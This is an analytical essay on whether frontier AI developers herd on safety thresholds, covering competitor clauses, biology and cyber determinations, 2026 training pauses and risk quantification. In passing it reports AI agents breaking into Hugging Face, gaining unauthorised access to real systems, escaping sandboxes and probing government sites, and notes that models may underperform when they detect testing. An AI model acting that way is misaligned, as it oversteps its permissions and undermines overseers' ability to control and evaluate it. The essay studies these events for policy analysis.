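Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the increases compound. After twelve releases, the level is $1.1^{12} \approx 3.1$ times the original. No developer has broken the rule, and each can honestly say that its own contribution was small.

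A fixed baseline would slow this growth, but only a limit on total risk would stop it. If each developer could add 10% of the original risk, twelve releases would still bring the total to $1 + 12 \times 0.1 = 2.2$ times the starting level.

Suppose each developer must stay more protective than the rival it responds to. If the models are equally capable, no developer's model can become riskier than that rival's, but the total risk can still rise a lot. Say one careless developer's model carries 10 units of risk and eleven other developers' models carry 2 each, for a total of 32. If those eleven loosen their safeguards until they are only just more protective than the careless developer's, each of their models stays below 10 units, but the total approaches 120.

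Here, too, a moving baseline makes later steps look smaller. The first developer to loosen its safeguards raises total risk from 32 to almost 40, or about 25%. The last developer makes the same change but raises the total by only about 7%, because the total is already much higher by then.

OpenAI's clause has elements of both rules. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival caps each model's risk, and the condition on overall risk should rule out the largest steps. But OpenAI gives no figure for a meaningful increase, so small increases could still compound. Google DeepMind's comparison with other public models is closer to the 10% rule, as is Meta's test of what a model uniquely enables. For security, Google DeepMind only has to match others, which limits the risk from each model but not the total.

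Anthropic's 2024 clause had neither limit in the wording GovAI quotes. In its current policy, Anthropic sets a different kind of floor for biological weapons by promising to maintain or improve its existing protections whatever its rivals do. This prevents those protections from gradually weakening to match the weakest developer's, unless Anthropic rewrites the policy again.

### The dispute over marginal risk

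Anthropic defends taking rivals into account with its argument against pausing unilaterally. It adds that a careful developer that fell behind would also lose its ability to do safety research. OpenAI makes a similar argument about losing ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). GovAI agrees that the problem is real but thinks Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation.

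The case for assessing marginal risk is strongest if attackers can easily switch between models. A terrorist who can get everything they need from a poorly protected model gains little from a well-protected one, so strengthening the second model's safeguards further would prevent few attacks. The sums above would then overstate the danger, because they count every model as a separate source of risk.

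But models are imperfect substitutes. If a developer's model is more capable than the poorly protected one, attackers have a reason to want it. And when no model is completely open to misuse, each additional one gives them another chance. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of getting past the safeguards on each of two models, the chance of getting past at least one would be $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$, almost double the chance with a single model.

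Critics fear that such clauses will lower every developer's safeguards to the level of the weakest. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported two reactions to OpenAI's clause. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom and that competitive pressure, not safety, governed decisions at such companies. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, said the race to the bottom was already speeding up. OpenAI has not yet announced any use of the clause.

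Anterola and colleagues describe how standards could fall across companies even without such a clause. Because outsiders can't easily compare thresholds, a company can adopt weaker ones and still claim that its commitments are similar to its competitors'. Those competitors then come under pressure to weaken their own thresholds. The researchers propose common minimum thresholds with a shared method of measurement, so that a company could no longer weaken its standards unnoticed.

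GovAI objects that keeping a strict promise with an escape clause gives a developer an incentive to argue that its marginal risk is small, even when it isn't. The people who want to release the model may also have to estimate how much risk it adds, with limited information about rivals' safeguards.

Anthropic's two main arguments are also in tension. Amodei says rivals reliably follow Anthropic's good practices, while the policy is based on the worry that they won't follow the demanding ones. Both can be true if rivals copy only the practices that are easy to adopt. In that case, the race to the top would produce plenty of reports and reviews, but much less of the security that could delay a release.

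### Matching upwards

Unlike the clauses that critics dislike, which can weaken a developer's safeguards, Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better protections can strengthen them. GovAI calls the promise a valuable addition and encourages other companies to copy it. A developer with this clause can raise its safeguards without new evidence about its own models, because a rival has shown that better safeguards are feasible.

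OpenAI's new monitoring shows how this might work. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has used detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the system uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

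If Anthropic had strong evidence that OpenAI's monitoring system was significantly better than its own, and could run it at a similar cost, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match it. Anthropic would then rely partly on OpenAI's judgement that the protection was worth a fifth of the computing power. If the system cost Anthropic twice as much, the promise would probably not apply, however much risk the monitoring removed.

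## The timing of decisions that a model had crossed a threshold

Even without a competitor clause, a developer can follow its rivals by waiting until one of them announces that a model has crossed a threshold, or may have, and then announcing the same about its own. These decisions are dated, so outsiders can check whether they come closer together than the gains in ability they are supposed to track. Some bunching would occur even without copying, because competing models tend to gain new abilities within months of each other.

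### Biology in 2025

In 2025, three companies took precautions over biological weapons within 71 days of each other. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections on 22 May. On 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as High capability in biology. On 1 August, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and reported that the model had reached an early warning level for the company's biological threshold.

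None of the three companies announced that a model had definitely crossed a threshold. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out the danger, as it had for earlier models, and cited the model's growing knowledge and an uplift trial. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe harm, and called its decision precautionary. Google DeepMind thought its model had enough knowledge of some stages of some weapons scenarios to justify an alert. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase "could not rule out" for the year's decisions as a group, which makes the companies' explanations sound more alike than they were.

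OpenAI expected its decision months in advance, although the order of the decisions suggests that it and Google DeepMind may have followed Anthropic. In February 2025, in the system card (a safety report on a model) for its deep research tool, OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. That same month, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that there was a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger protections. Neither company had yet decided that a model had crossed the threshold, so neither could have based its forecast on the other's decision. In June, OpenAI outlined the safeguards it was preparing, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had acted by then, which may have influenced how fast OpenAI moved.

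Whether 71 days is a suspiciously short time depends on how far apart the companies' models were. Suppose each of three companies reaches the relevant ability at a random moment in a window of $W$ days, independently of the others. The chance that all three moments fall within $d$ days of each other is

$$3\left(\frac{d}{W}\right)^2-2\left(\frac{d}{W}\right)^3$$

With $d = 71$, this probability is about 62% if the window is four months long and about 10% if it is a year. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If he is right, the cluster is unremarkable. Companies also tend to announce determinations when they launch a model, and they take their rivals into account when timing launches. Competition over launch dates could therefore bunch the determinations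 even if the safety teams ignored each other.

Similar tests may have had the same effect. A developer can rule out a danger only while its models still fail some of the relevant tests. Once models pass nearly all of them, developers using similar tests can no longer rule out the danger, and they reach this point at about the same time, whether or not the real danger has grown. Anthropic reports in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that the model did so well on many of the objectively scored tests that the company had to rely more on trends and on its staff's impressions. Almost a year after Opus 4, Anthropic still found it hard to be confident whether a model had crossed the lower biological threshold.

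xAI did not join the cluster. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, eight days before ChatGPT agent, without a safety report. The report it published six weeks later described filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons, but xAI did not declare that the model had crossed a threshold. Its framework had no capability threshold of this kind to apply. xAI may have added or disclosed the filters because its rivals had, but it did not copy their form of decision. Meta is a poor comparison, because its most recent models, the Llama 4 family from April 2025, were generally less capable.

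### Cyberattacks in 2026

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early warning level for cyberattacks, the first such alarm from any of the three leading companies. That December, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could reach the High capability level, according to a Bloomberg item, *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026, it deployed the first model it treated as High.

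Anthropic had no cyber threshold, but in April it took a stricter step than OpenAI had by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public. It offered the model only to partners that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic states in a footnote that this decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

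Anthropic's main evidence was that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and write working attacks that exploited them, with very little human help. The model also solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, in all ten attempts at each. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

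Outside testers, whom Anthropic doesn't name, got more mixed results. An early version of the model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the testers concluded only that it could attack small, weakly protected networks without help. It failed on a simulated network of industrial equipment. In a harder test, it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so these results are a lower bound on its abilities.

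On 7 August, four months after Anthropic withheld its model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It cited its own handling of biology in June 2025 as a precedent and did not mention Anthropic. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the finding was preliminary. OpenAI confirmed it on 1 September after further tests.

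Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

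Mythos Preview would probably have rated at least High by OpenAI's standards. Whether it would have rated Critical is debatable, because it could attack major operating systems and browsers but could not escape a well-configured sandbox. OpenAI responded to High models by strengthening its safeguards with each launch, whereas Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview altogether. OpenAI later rated Astra Critical but planned to release it broadly, with its most advanced cyber functions limited at first to a small group of testers. Anthropic was therefore stricter in April than OpenAI was in September, even though Anthropic's model was probably less capable. If OpenAI had been copying Anthropic's judgement of the danger, it would have been more likely to withhold Astra too.

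OpenAI may simply have had better safeguards by September. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to get around cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also changed its approach once it had safeguards it trusted. By June it was offering the same underlying model in two versions, according to Lawfare. Mythos 5 had few safeguards and was open only to Glasswing participants, while Fable 5 was for general use and passed questions about cybersecurity, chemistry and biology to a less capable model.

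Both companies ended up giving the public a version with safeguards and defenders special access. OpenAI may have borrowed this arrangement from Anthropic. But it is also a fairly obvious answer to a shared problem, because finding flaws in software is as useful for fixing it as for attacking it.

The US government caused at least one restriction that could be mistaken for a company's own judgement of risk. On 12 June 2026 the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A rival that tightened access in the following weeks might have done so to avoid a similar order, without changing its view of the danger.

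### The pauses of 2026

| Company and step | When it began | When the company announced it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | After the Hugging Face breach in July | 18 August |
| Anthropic: pause of several weeks in higher-risk reinforcement learning | After incidents it disclosed on 30 July | 31 August |
| OpenAI: pause in training and evaluating its most capable models | 20 September | 25–26 September |
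| Anthropic: delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, and a pause in general releases | Training had been due to start in November | 30 November |

Judging by the announcements, Anthropic changed its mind in August and followed OpenAI. On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging. Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own on 31 August.

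The pauses happened in a different order from the announcements. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and had already resumed most of it. Several weeks is longer than the thirteen days between the announcements, so Anthropic must have paused before OpenAI announced its pause. Anthropic's staff could have heard about OpenAI's pause privately, but could not have been reacting to the announcement.

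Both companies had just had similar accidents. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a testing partner's environment mistakenly gave them internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta disclosed an incident too. Similar models had failed in similar ways within weeks, which is close to a textbook example of a common cause for the timing of the companies' decisions.

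But the companies did not discover their incidents independently. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's disclosure "prompted our investigation in July" and showed that it needed to harden the sandbox itself. Anthropic later used details of the Hugging Face breach to build simulations for testing its own models. OpenAI did not name a rival in its announcements of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September.

Anthropic learned from OpenAI's evidence rather than deferring to its decision. It reviewed its records, found incidents of its own and fixed the weaknesses they revealed. OpenAI had published what went wrong, so Anthropic, unlike someone in a cascade, could check whether its models had the same problem.

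Employees may also have pushed both companies to pause. More than 1,100 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. However, the accidents that prompted the letter gave the companies reason enough to pause without it. The letter might better explain why the companies publicised their pauses. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

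OpenAI had its own reasons for its second pause. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI's agents had escaped a secure sandbox the weekend before the announcement, and the improvements it had made after the Hugging Face incident had proved insufficient. The company had also just disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

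These failures were specific to OpenAI and were weaker evidence about Anthropic's models. Anthropic announced its delay about ten weeks after OpenAI's second pause began, later than would be expected if it had been copying OpenAI's decisions. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that he denied any incident had caused the delay. Lotz quotes him mentioning competitors, but only to show how much Anthropic could lose by delaying in such a close race.

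Anthropic also had a reason that didn't depend on OpenAI, because it decided in November that it had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. As part of its response, it will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using the model to improve its successors. Amodei proposes a longer wait in legislation, perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

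The delay may also have helped Anthropic's reputation. The company had gone public on 19 November, when more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. In September, Nolan had already described Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to look the most attentive to safety without falling too far behind. Gizmodo was harsher, saying their calls for a slowdown made them look like champions of safety without requiring much of them.

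Concern for reputation would explain why companies publicise their pauses and perhaps why they keep them short, but it is a weaker explanation for the work they did during the pauses. In the summer, OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. By November, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely into alignment, security and related work, and it was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These measures were an expensive way to improve a company's reputation, although investors evidently did not object.

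### Equally capable models

Determinations become more common as models improve, and so do earlier determinations by rivals, which makes their effects hard to separate. The most helpful comparison would therefore be between models of equal measured ability that received different determinations. Researchers could ask whether a developer is more likely to declare that a model has crossed a threshold when a rival has already declared it of a similar model:

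$$\Delta = P(\text{declared}\mid a,\ \text{rival has declared}) - P(\text{declared}\mid a,\ \text{no rival has declared})$$

Here $a$ is the model's ability as measured by outside tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers declare a crossing for eight of ten equally capable models when a rival has done so, but for only three of ten when no rival has. Then $\Delta$ is 50 percentage points, which would suggest that developers give a lot of weight to their rivals' decisions. If they judged only by ability, $\Delta$ would be close to zero. The comparison would also have to allow for differences in thresholds. Anthropic, for example, has no cyber threshold, so it cannot declare that a model has crossed one.

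Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same underlying ability, but they come from one company, and the difference in access reflects their safeguards. Grok 4 and ChatGPT agent came out eight days apart, but xAI had no equivalent threshold to apply. Mythos Preview and Astra are the most promising pair because they come from rival companies that responded differently, but the results the companies relied on when announcing their decisions don't put the two models on a common scale. Anthropic used Cybench, CyberGym and attacks on the Firefox browser, while OpenAI used ExploitBench and expert assessments.

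Outside testers can compare different companies' models by running them on the same simulated networks. They would need to switch off the safeguards and give each model the same computing budget, because a model that stops at its limit may look weaker than it is. The UK AI Security Institute is in a good position to do this because developers already give it access to models with their cyber safeguards removed.

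Even a perfectly matched pair would leave some doubt about herding, because a rival's announcement can contain real evidence, as OpenAI's did in July. The embedded evaluators that Amodei has brought into Anthropic might resolve that doubt if their employee-like access includes draft determinations written before a rival's announcement.

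## The risk analysis published in support of the thresholds

A developer that set its thresholds through its own analysis should be able to show that analysis, even if it withholds the sensitive parts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes such an analysis. The developer first decides how much risk it will accept, expressed as a likelihood and a severity of harm. It then models how a capability could lead to that harm, starting with a few important scenarios because nobody can list every use of a general-purpose technology. Finally, it sets its capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

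Other industries already have such limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies use the risk limit to help set capability thresholds, then base most decisions on capabilities, which are easier to measure. They advise against relying on risk estimates alone, because the estimates are unreliable and a hard limit would tempt a company to produce low ones. Choosing the limit in advance still helps, because a company that has just built a model has strong incentives to find its risk acceptable.

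### What the frameworks leave out

| Developer | Tolerable likelihood | Scale of harm | Link from capability to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Described in words |
| Anthropic | None; rates current risk as "low", "very low" and so on | Existential threats or destabilised global systems | Described in words, with test results |
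| Google DeepMind | None | "Severe", without a figure | Reference scenarios |

None of the three companies states all the parts of the derivation. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest in form, since "additional expected harm" combines likelihood with severity, but it gives no number to compare a model with. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too lax, but it can also make it too strict if attackers have no access to the model or society has good defences.

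Without a stated likelihood, policies with the same definition of severe harm could accept very different levels of risk. Suppose two companies both define severe harm as 2,000 deaths. If one accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of that each year and the other accepts a 1 in 100 chance, the first accepts 0.2 expected deaths a year and the second accepts 20.

### Fifty people or thousands

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage, which is much lower than OpenAI's bar. An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under these laws but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

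OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. That is a reason to set a high bar, but not to set it at thousands of deaths rather than hundreds. The states' figures look equally round. Their $1 billion and 50 people come to $20 million per person, while the lowest figures that fit OpenAI's definition, $200 billion and 2,000 people, come to $100 million per person. The two pairs of figures therefore can't both have come from the same calculation of what a life is worth.

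A legislature has more standing than a company to draw such a line without a calculation. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk society should bear.

Anthropic explicitly declines to adopt any legal definition of "catastrophic risk" in its policy and uses the term in what it calls its plain meaning. Its threshold for novel weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed an estimated 7 to 13 million people, according to a paper quoted in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The scales in use run from dozens of deaths to millions. A definition of harm would be one of the easiest parts of a framework to copy, but these developers evidently didn't copy theirs from each other.

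### A cyber threshold in numbers

The most explicit derivation comes from outside the companies. Anterola and colleagues apply their formula for expected harm (attempts × chance of success × harm per success) to ten kinds of cybercrime. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI.

One of the ten is ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals take over a company's network and demand payment. The researchers estimate how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it.

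| | Without AI | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 60% |
| Harm per success | $4 million | $4 million |
| Expected harm per year | $100 billion | $12 billion |

The 60% comes from a simulated attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts. The researchers assume that AI would increase the number of attempted attacks by 10%. The right-hand column includes only attacks that would not otherwise happen, so they don't need to subtract the $100 billion.

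That choice also leaves out any help the model gives existing criminals. If it raised their chance of success from 50% to 60%, the extra harm would be 50,000 × 0.1 × $4 million = $20 billion, and the model's total contribution would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

The figure also depends on who can use the model. The researchers double it to $24 billion if anyone can download the model. If only vetted customers have access, they instead multiply it by 0.009, which gives $108 million.

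Across all ten kinds of crime, public access would add $67.9 billion a year. The researchers compare this with the billion-dollar figure in the state laws, although that figure applies to a single incident rather than a year's total. Safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with public access to bring the annual total below a billion.

But the calculation does not produce a capability threshold, because models that fail the test and models that pass it are both far over the limit. By the same figures, even a model that never completed the simulated attack would add $49.9 billion, mainly through phishing, fraud and simple malware. Anterola and colleagues therefore justify their proposed minimum threshold in another way. Under that threshold, a developer should strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack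 at all within a fixed computing budget. No model had done so before 2026, and the researchers say the threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

Those figures could change a great deal. The $500 billion estimate has a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the researchers chose the numbers for the ten crimes to add up to it. When they estimate the chance of taking over a network by multiplying the chances of completing each stage, they get 8.4% instead of 60%, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. They also ignore the help AI gives defenders, which is probably greatest against the common crimes that make up most of the total.

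Publishing rough inputs is still useful because critics can challenge each one. Copying would also be easier to detect if each company published its own inputs.

### Why biology has no figure

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection. Because an attacker has to complete every stage, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each one. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1 in 1,000 chance of then completing all the other stages. A perfect AI planner would raise the overall chance only from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. Current models help most with information, while the hardest stages depend on materials and practical skill. But the researchers warn that laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are lowering those barriers.

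Developers have no solid data to put into the formula for biological risk. There have been effectively no sophisticated modern attacks, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Breach reports can show that a cybersecurity estimate is wrong, but experts in biology can only make their guesses more precise, not check them against past attacks. No existing test that covers the whole process is both still difficult for the best models and validated by several companies.

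Nobody is yet able to calculate the risk, so the similar wording of the companies' lower biology thresholds must come from judgement rather than separate calculations. The companies may have formed that judgement separately, taken it from the same experts or borrowed it from each other.

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for a condition that all three companies have implicitly accepted, rather than modelling harm. They propose progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. They note that this is equivalent in one respect to Anthropic's doubling for a year. Three months at five times the normal rate gives 12 months of extra progress, since (5 − 1) × 3 = 12, and so does a year at double the rate. If OpenAI's "several months" means three, its threshold is closer to Anthropic's than the wording suggests. But a common standard built from the companies'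 existing thresholds would contain any mistake they had copied from each other.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who don't. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants had two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and another group could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

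| Group | Average score | Score relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

The measured score for Opus 4 did not reach Anthropic's threshold for stronger protections, which was 2.8 times the control group's score, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic strengthened the protections anyway, which the margin of error helps to explain. If the true score for Opus 4 was anywhere from 50% to 76%, it was between 2.0 and 3.0 times the control group's, so Anthropic could not rule out that it had reached the threshold.

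This trial is some of the best public evidence that a developer judged the danger for itself. Anthropic collected expensive evidence about its own models, set a cutoff of 2.8 and published a result of 2.53. That result fell on the inconvenient side of the cutoff, because a company looking for an excuse to relax could have cited it. But Anthropic lists the cutoff beside the results without deriving it from a tolerable level of harm. It also did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6. It now reserves such trials for weaker models that might not need the stronger protections, and applies those protections to any model at least as capable as Opus 4.

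Anthropic has run other trials with a threshold of 2. Anterola and colleagues report that Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Opus 4.5 scored 1.97, but that Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the published scores had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. A model may also underperform if it detects that it is being tested.

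Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but a trial of this size could find no significant difference even if AI doubled novices' success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of novices succeed without AI and 10% with it. In two groups of about 76, roughly four people would succeed without AI and eight with it, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. Developers had also released more capable models by the time the trial's results appeared.

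*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) is more alarming. It argues, using examples of models' answers, that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons, and it calls for tests built around the elements an attacker needs to succeed. The examples concern the guidance models can give, while the laboratory trial measured what novices could do with it. The paper and the trial could both be right if novices often fail to carry out good instructions. A developer could read this evidence carefully and defend either a strict threshold or a loose one.

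### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published Risk Reports, which assess the danger posed by all its models and the safeguards around them. Its policy requires a new report every three to six months. In the first, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low", the risks from sabotage by AI and from known weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty.

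The reports contain reasoning that the policy leaves out. For example, Anthropic prioritizes biological agents that could cause a pandemic because it thinks chemical attacks would have to be repeated many times to do comparable damage, which would give the authorities a chance to detect them. Anthropic had dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its policy without explanation, but in the reports it explains that access to materials limits these weapons more than knowledge does. OpenAI had already published much the same argument, so the explanation doesn't settle whether Anthropic followed OpenAI.

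Publishing more reasoning does not guarantee that the reasoning is better. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" risk rating, partly because of problems with analytical rigour, though this doesn't mean that the risk was high. METR had received non-public material for this review and also drew on an earlier one. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the earlier review gave it access to five passages missing from the public version of the report it covered, and to answers to more than two dozen questions. If the public argument looked weak only because Anthropic had withheld the rest, METR should have found the fuller version more convincing.

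In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The August report contains a more formal model of how misalignment could lead to catastrophe but treats weapons and automated research more loosely, according to the commentary *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the ratings have no strict definitions, so the choice between "very low" and "low" rests partly on impressions.

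Anthropic's rating of the risk from biological weapons shows a drawback of ratings without numbers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with such weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. During that period, Anthropic had rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". Mowshowitz notes that in August it changed February's rating to "low". If Anthropic had originally published a numerical estimate with its calculation, outsiders could have worked out how much the missing filters mattered.

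Anthropic is more precise about whether AI could replace its research staff. Mowshowitz describes an internal test called CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and an unreleased model scored 62.8%. The 85% figure is still a judgement, but it ties the wording of the threshold to a result that Anthropic can measure, on problems that its rivals don't have.

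### Revisions with reasons

Anthropic also reworded two of its thresholds in 2026 after trying to apply them. Its threshold for novel weapons originally asked whether a model could "significantly help" teams with moderate resources and expert support. In April, as Anterola and colleagues report, Anthropic acknowledged that many existing models already met this threshold on a literal reading, but said that reading didn't match the risks its policy was about. In May it changed the question to whether a model could stand in for scarce experts.

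In July, Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold so that it isn't crossed when overall progress is constant or slowing, even if AI is speeding up research. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold was meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that progress would continue at the same pace if other factors kept cancelling out AI's contribution.

These revisions are good evidence that Anthropic was not simply following its rivals. OpenAI's thresholds had not changed since April 2025, and Google DeepMind had no separate threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic found the problems by applying its own wording to its models.

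Both changes still made the thresholds harder to cross. Mowshowitz worries that the new wording of the biological threshold covers only models that can replace experts and leaves out other ways a model could help. He also expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. Koessler and colleagues hoped to prevent this kind of after-the-fact reasoning. A developer that reasons independently of its rivals can still be influenced by its own wish to release a model.

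### Copying, immature science or secrecy

The analysis is missing largely because the science is immature. Anterola and colleagues had no model to release and set out to quantify thresholds, but they could not derive a threshold from expected harm for either biology or cyberattacks. A company's failure to publish such a derivation is therefore weak evidence that it copied other developers.

Secrecy explains some of the remaining gaps in the published analysis. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves a threat model for each danger the company tracks, so OpenAI probably has more analysis than the summaries in its framework. Anthropic sensibly removes some details about weapons from its Risk Reports for public safety, since an account of where attackers usually fail could help them succeed. METR's review suggests that secrecy is not the whole explanation, though the review covered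 only one section of one report.

If developers were following a leader, the followers should have published less analysis of their own. Anthropic published the first framework and has published the most analysis, which fits that pattern. But OpenAI was the first to define a threshold in terms of novices, and how much a company publishes is a poor measure of how much work it has done. Most of the evidence of independent thought also comes from Anthropic, so it can't show whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached their thresholds separately.

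All three companies leave out a tolerable likelihood, and reputational herding explains this omission better than it explains the others. The first company to name an acceptable number of deaths would face the public reaction alone, so each has a reason to wait. Immature science and secrecy don't explain the omission, because a company can decide what chance of a thousand deaths it would accept without laboratory results, and publishing the answer would not help anyone build a weapon. Such limits might be hard to apply while estimates are so poor, but Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies start experimenting with them anyway. Herding may still not be the cause, since each company's lawyers could have independently advised against naming a limit.

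## Common advisers, laws and agreements as causes of similarity

Outside influences other than lawyers could also have led companies to the same choices. The leading developers have drawn on the same two expert bodies, accepted the same deadline at the Seoul summit and come under the same few laws. Since September 2026 they have also openly discussed common standards.

### METR and the first frameworks

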